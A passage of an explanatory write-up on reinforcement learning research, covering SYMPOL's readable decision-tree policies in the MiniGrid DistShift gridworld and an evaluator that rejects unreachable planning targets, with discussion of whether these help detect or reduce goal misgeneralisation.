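If the policy is readable, designers can look for the fault themselves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* includes a decision-tree case study in which neither the goal nor the lava moves during training. The case study first appeared in Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method, SYMPOL, uses PPO to train a decision tree that chooses the agent's moves. The critic doesn't choose moves, so it remains an ordinary neural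 network.

Trees are hard to train this way because a yes-or-no test doesn't respond to small adjustments. SYMPOL rounds the result of each test to yes or no when the agent acts, but ignores this rounding when it calculates how to improve the tree. The trees can have up to 255 nodes, but they averaged about 50 across the benchmark tasks after redundant branches were removed.

The gridworld in the case study is DistShift, a task from the MiniGrid collection. SYMPOL's average score there was 0.939, close to the 0.951 of a standard neural network. Each test in its tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square near the agent. Together, the tests make the agent keep an empty square on the left, so that it follows the wall, and avoid stepping into lava. The agent reaches the goal without having learned to look for it, because the wall happens to lead there.

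Marton and colleagues could tell this from the tree alone. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. Marton and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralisation, but it fits the definition of a capability failure better, because the agent had only a habit that stopped working. A mouse with the wrong goal would still walk competently to the empty corner.

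Others have trained a neural network first and then fitted a tree to its behaviour. If the tree differs from the network, a designer who reads it learns little about the network. In several other tasks, the fitted trees did much worse than the networks they came from. In DistShift, however, the fitted trees scored 0.952 and 0.954, so SYMPOL's direct training did not give it a higher score there.

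Marton and colleagues repaired the agent by retraining it with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree identifies the goal, and the agent walks into it. They had found the problem by reading the original tree, but they fixed it by training on levels that separate the goal from its usual place. Designers who can't produce such levels would know from the tree not to trust the agent, but would still need another way to improve it.

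### Rejecting targets that cannot be reached

Some agents plan by generating a target, a future state to aim for, and then working out how to get there. The network that generates targets can propose impossible ones. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate evaluator that filters these out.

The main test is a 12×12 gridworld where the agent must find a sword and a shield among lava squares before it approaches a monster. Some targets are impossible from the start, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Others become impossible along the way. For example, the agent can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can't return to any state in which it has no sword.

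The evaluator estimates D, the number of steps the agent will need to reach a target. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

D(present state) = 1 + D(next state)

with D set to 0 when the agent reaches the target and to infinity when the episode ends without it. For a target three steps away, the estimates settle at 3, 2 and 1. For an impossible target, nothing ever anchors the count, so the estimate keeps rising and the planner learns to discard the target.

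This works only if the evaluator also trains on impossible targets. The agent may have reached some of these, such as states without the sword, earlier or in other episodes, but it can never reach the permanently impossible ones. So only half of the training examples pair a state with a target from the same episode. A quarter use targets from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter use targets the generator proposes.

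One of the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested was Skipper. About 3% of the targets it generated were permanently impossible, and 5% were temporarily impossible. Over 20 random seeds, the evaluator made Skipper pursue such targets less often and perform better in unfamiliar layouts. It also helped two other planners.

In his thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that the evaluator also reduces goal misgeneralisation, because it can reject "mis-generalized targets". That holds when the wrong target is also out of reach. For example, if a planner in Keys and Chests proposed the keys displayed at the top of the screen as a target, an evaluator could learn that the agent can never reach them. But the mouse in a maze can always reach the corner, so the evaluator has no reason to reject it. The decision to go there depends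 on the planner's estimate of reward, which it learned in mazes where the corner always held the cheese.
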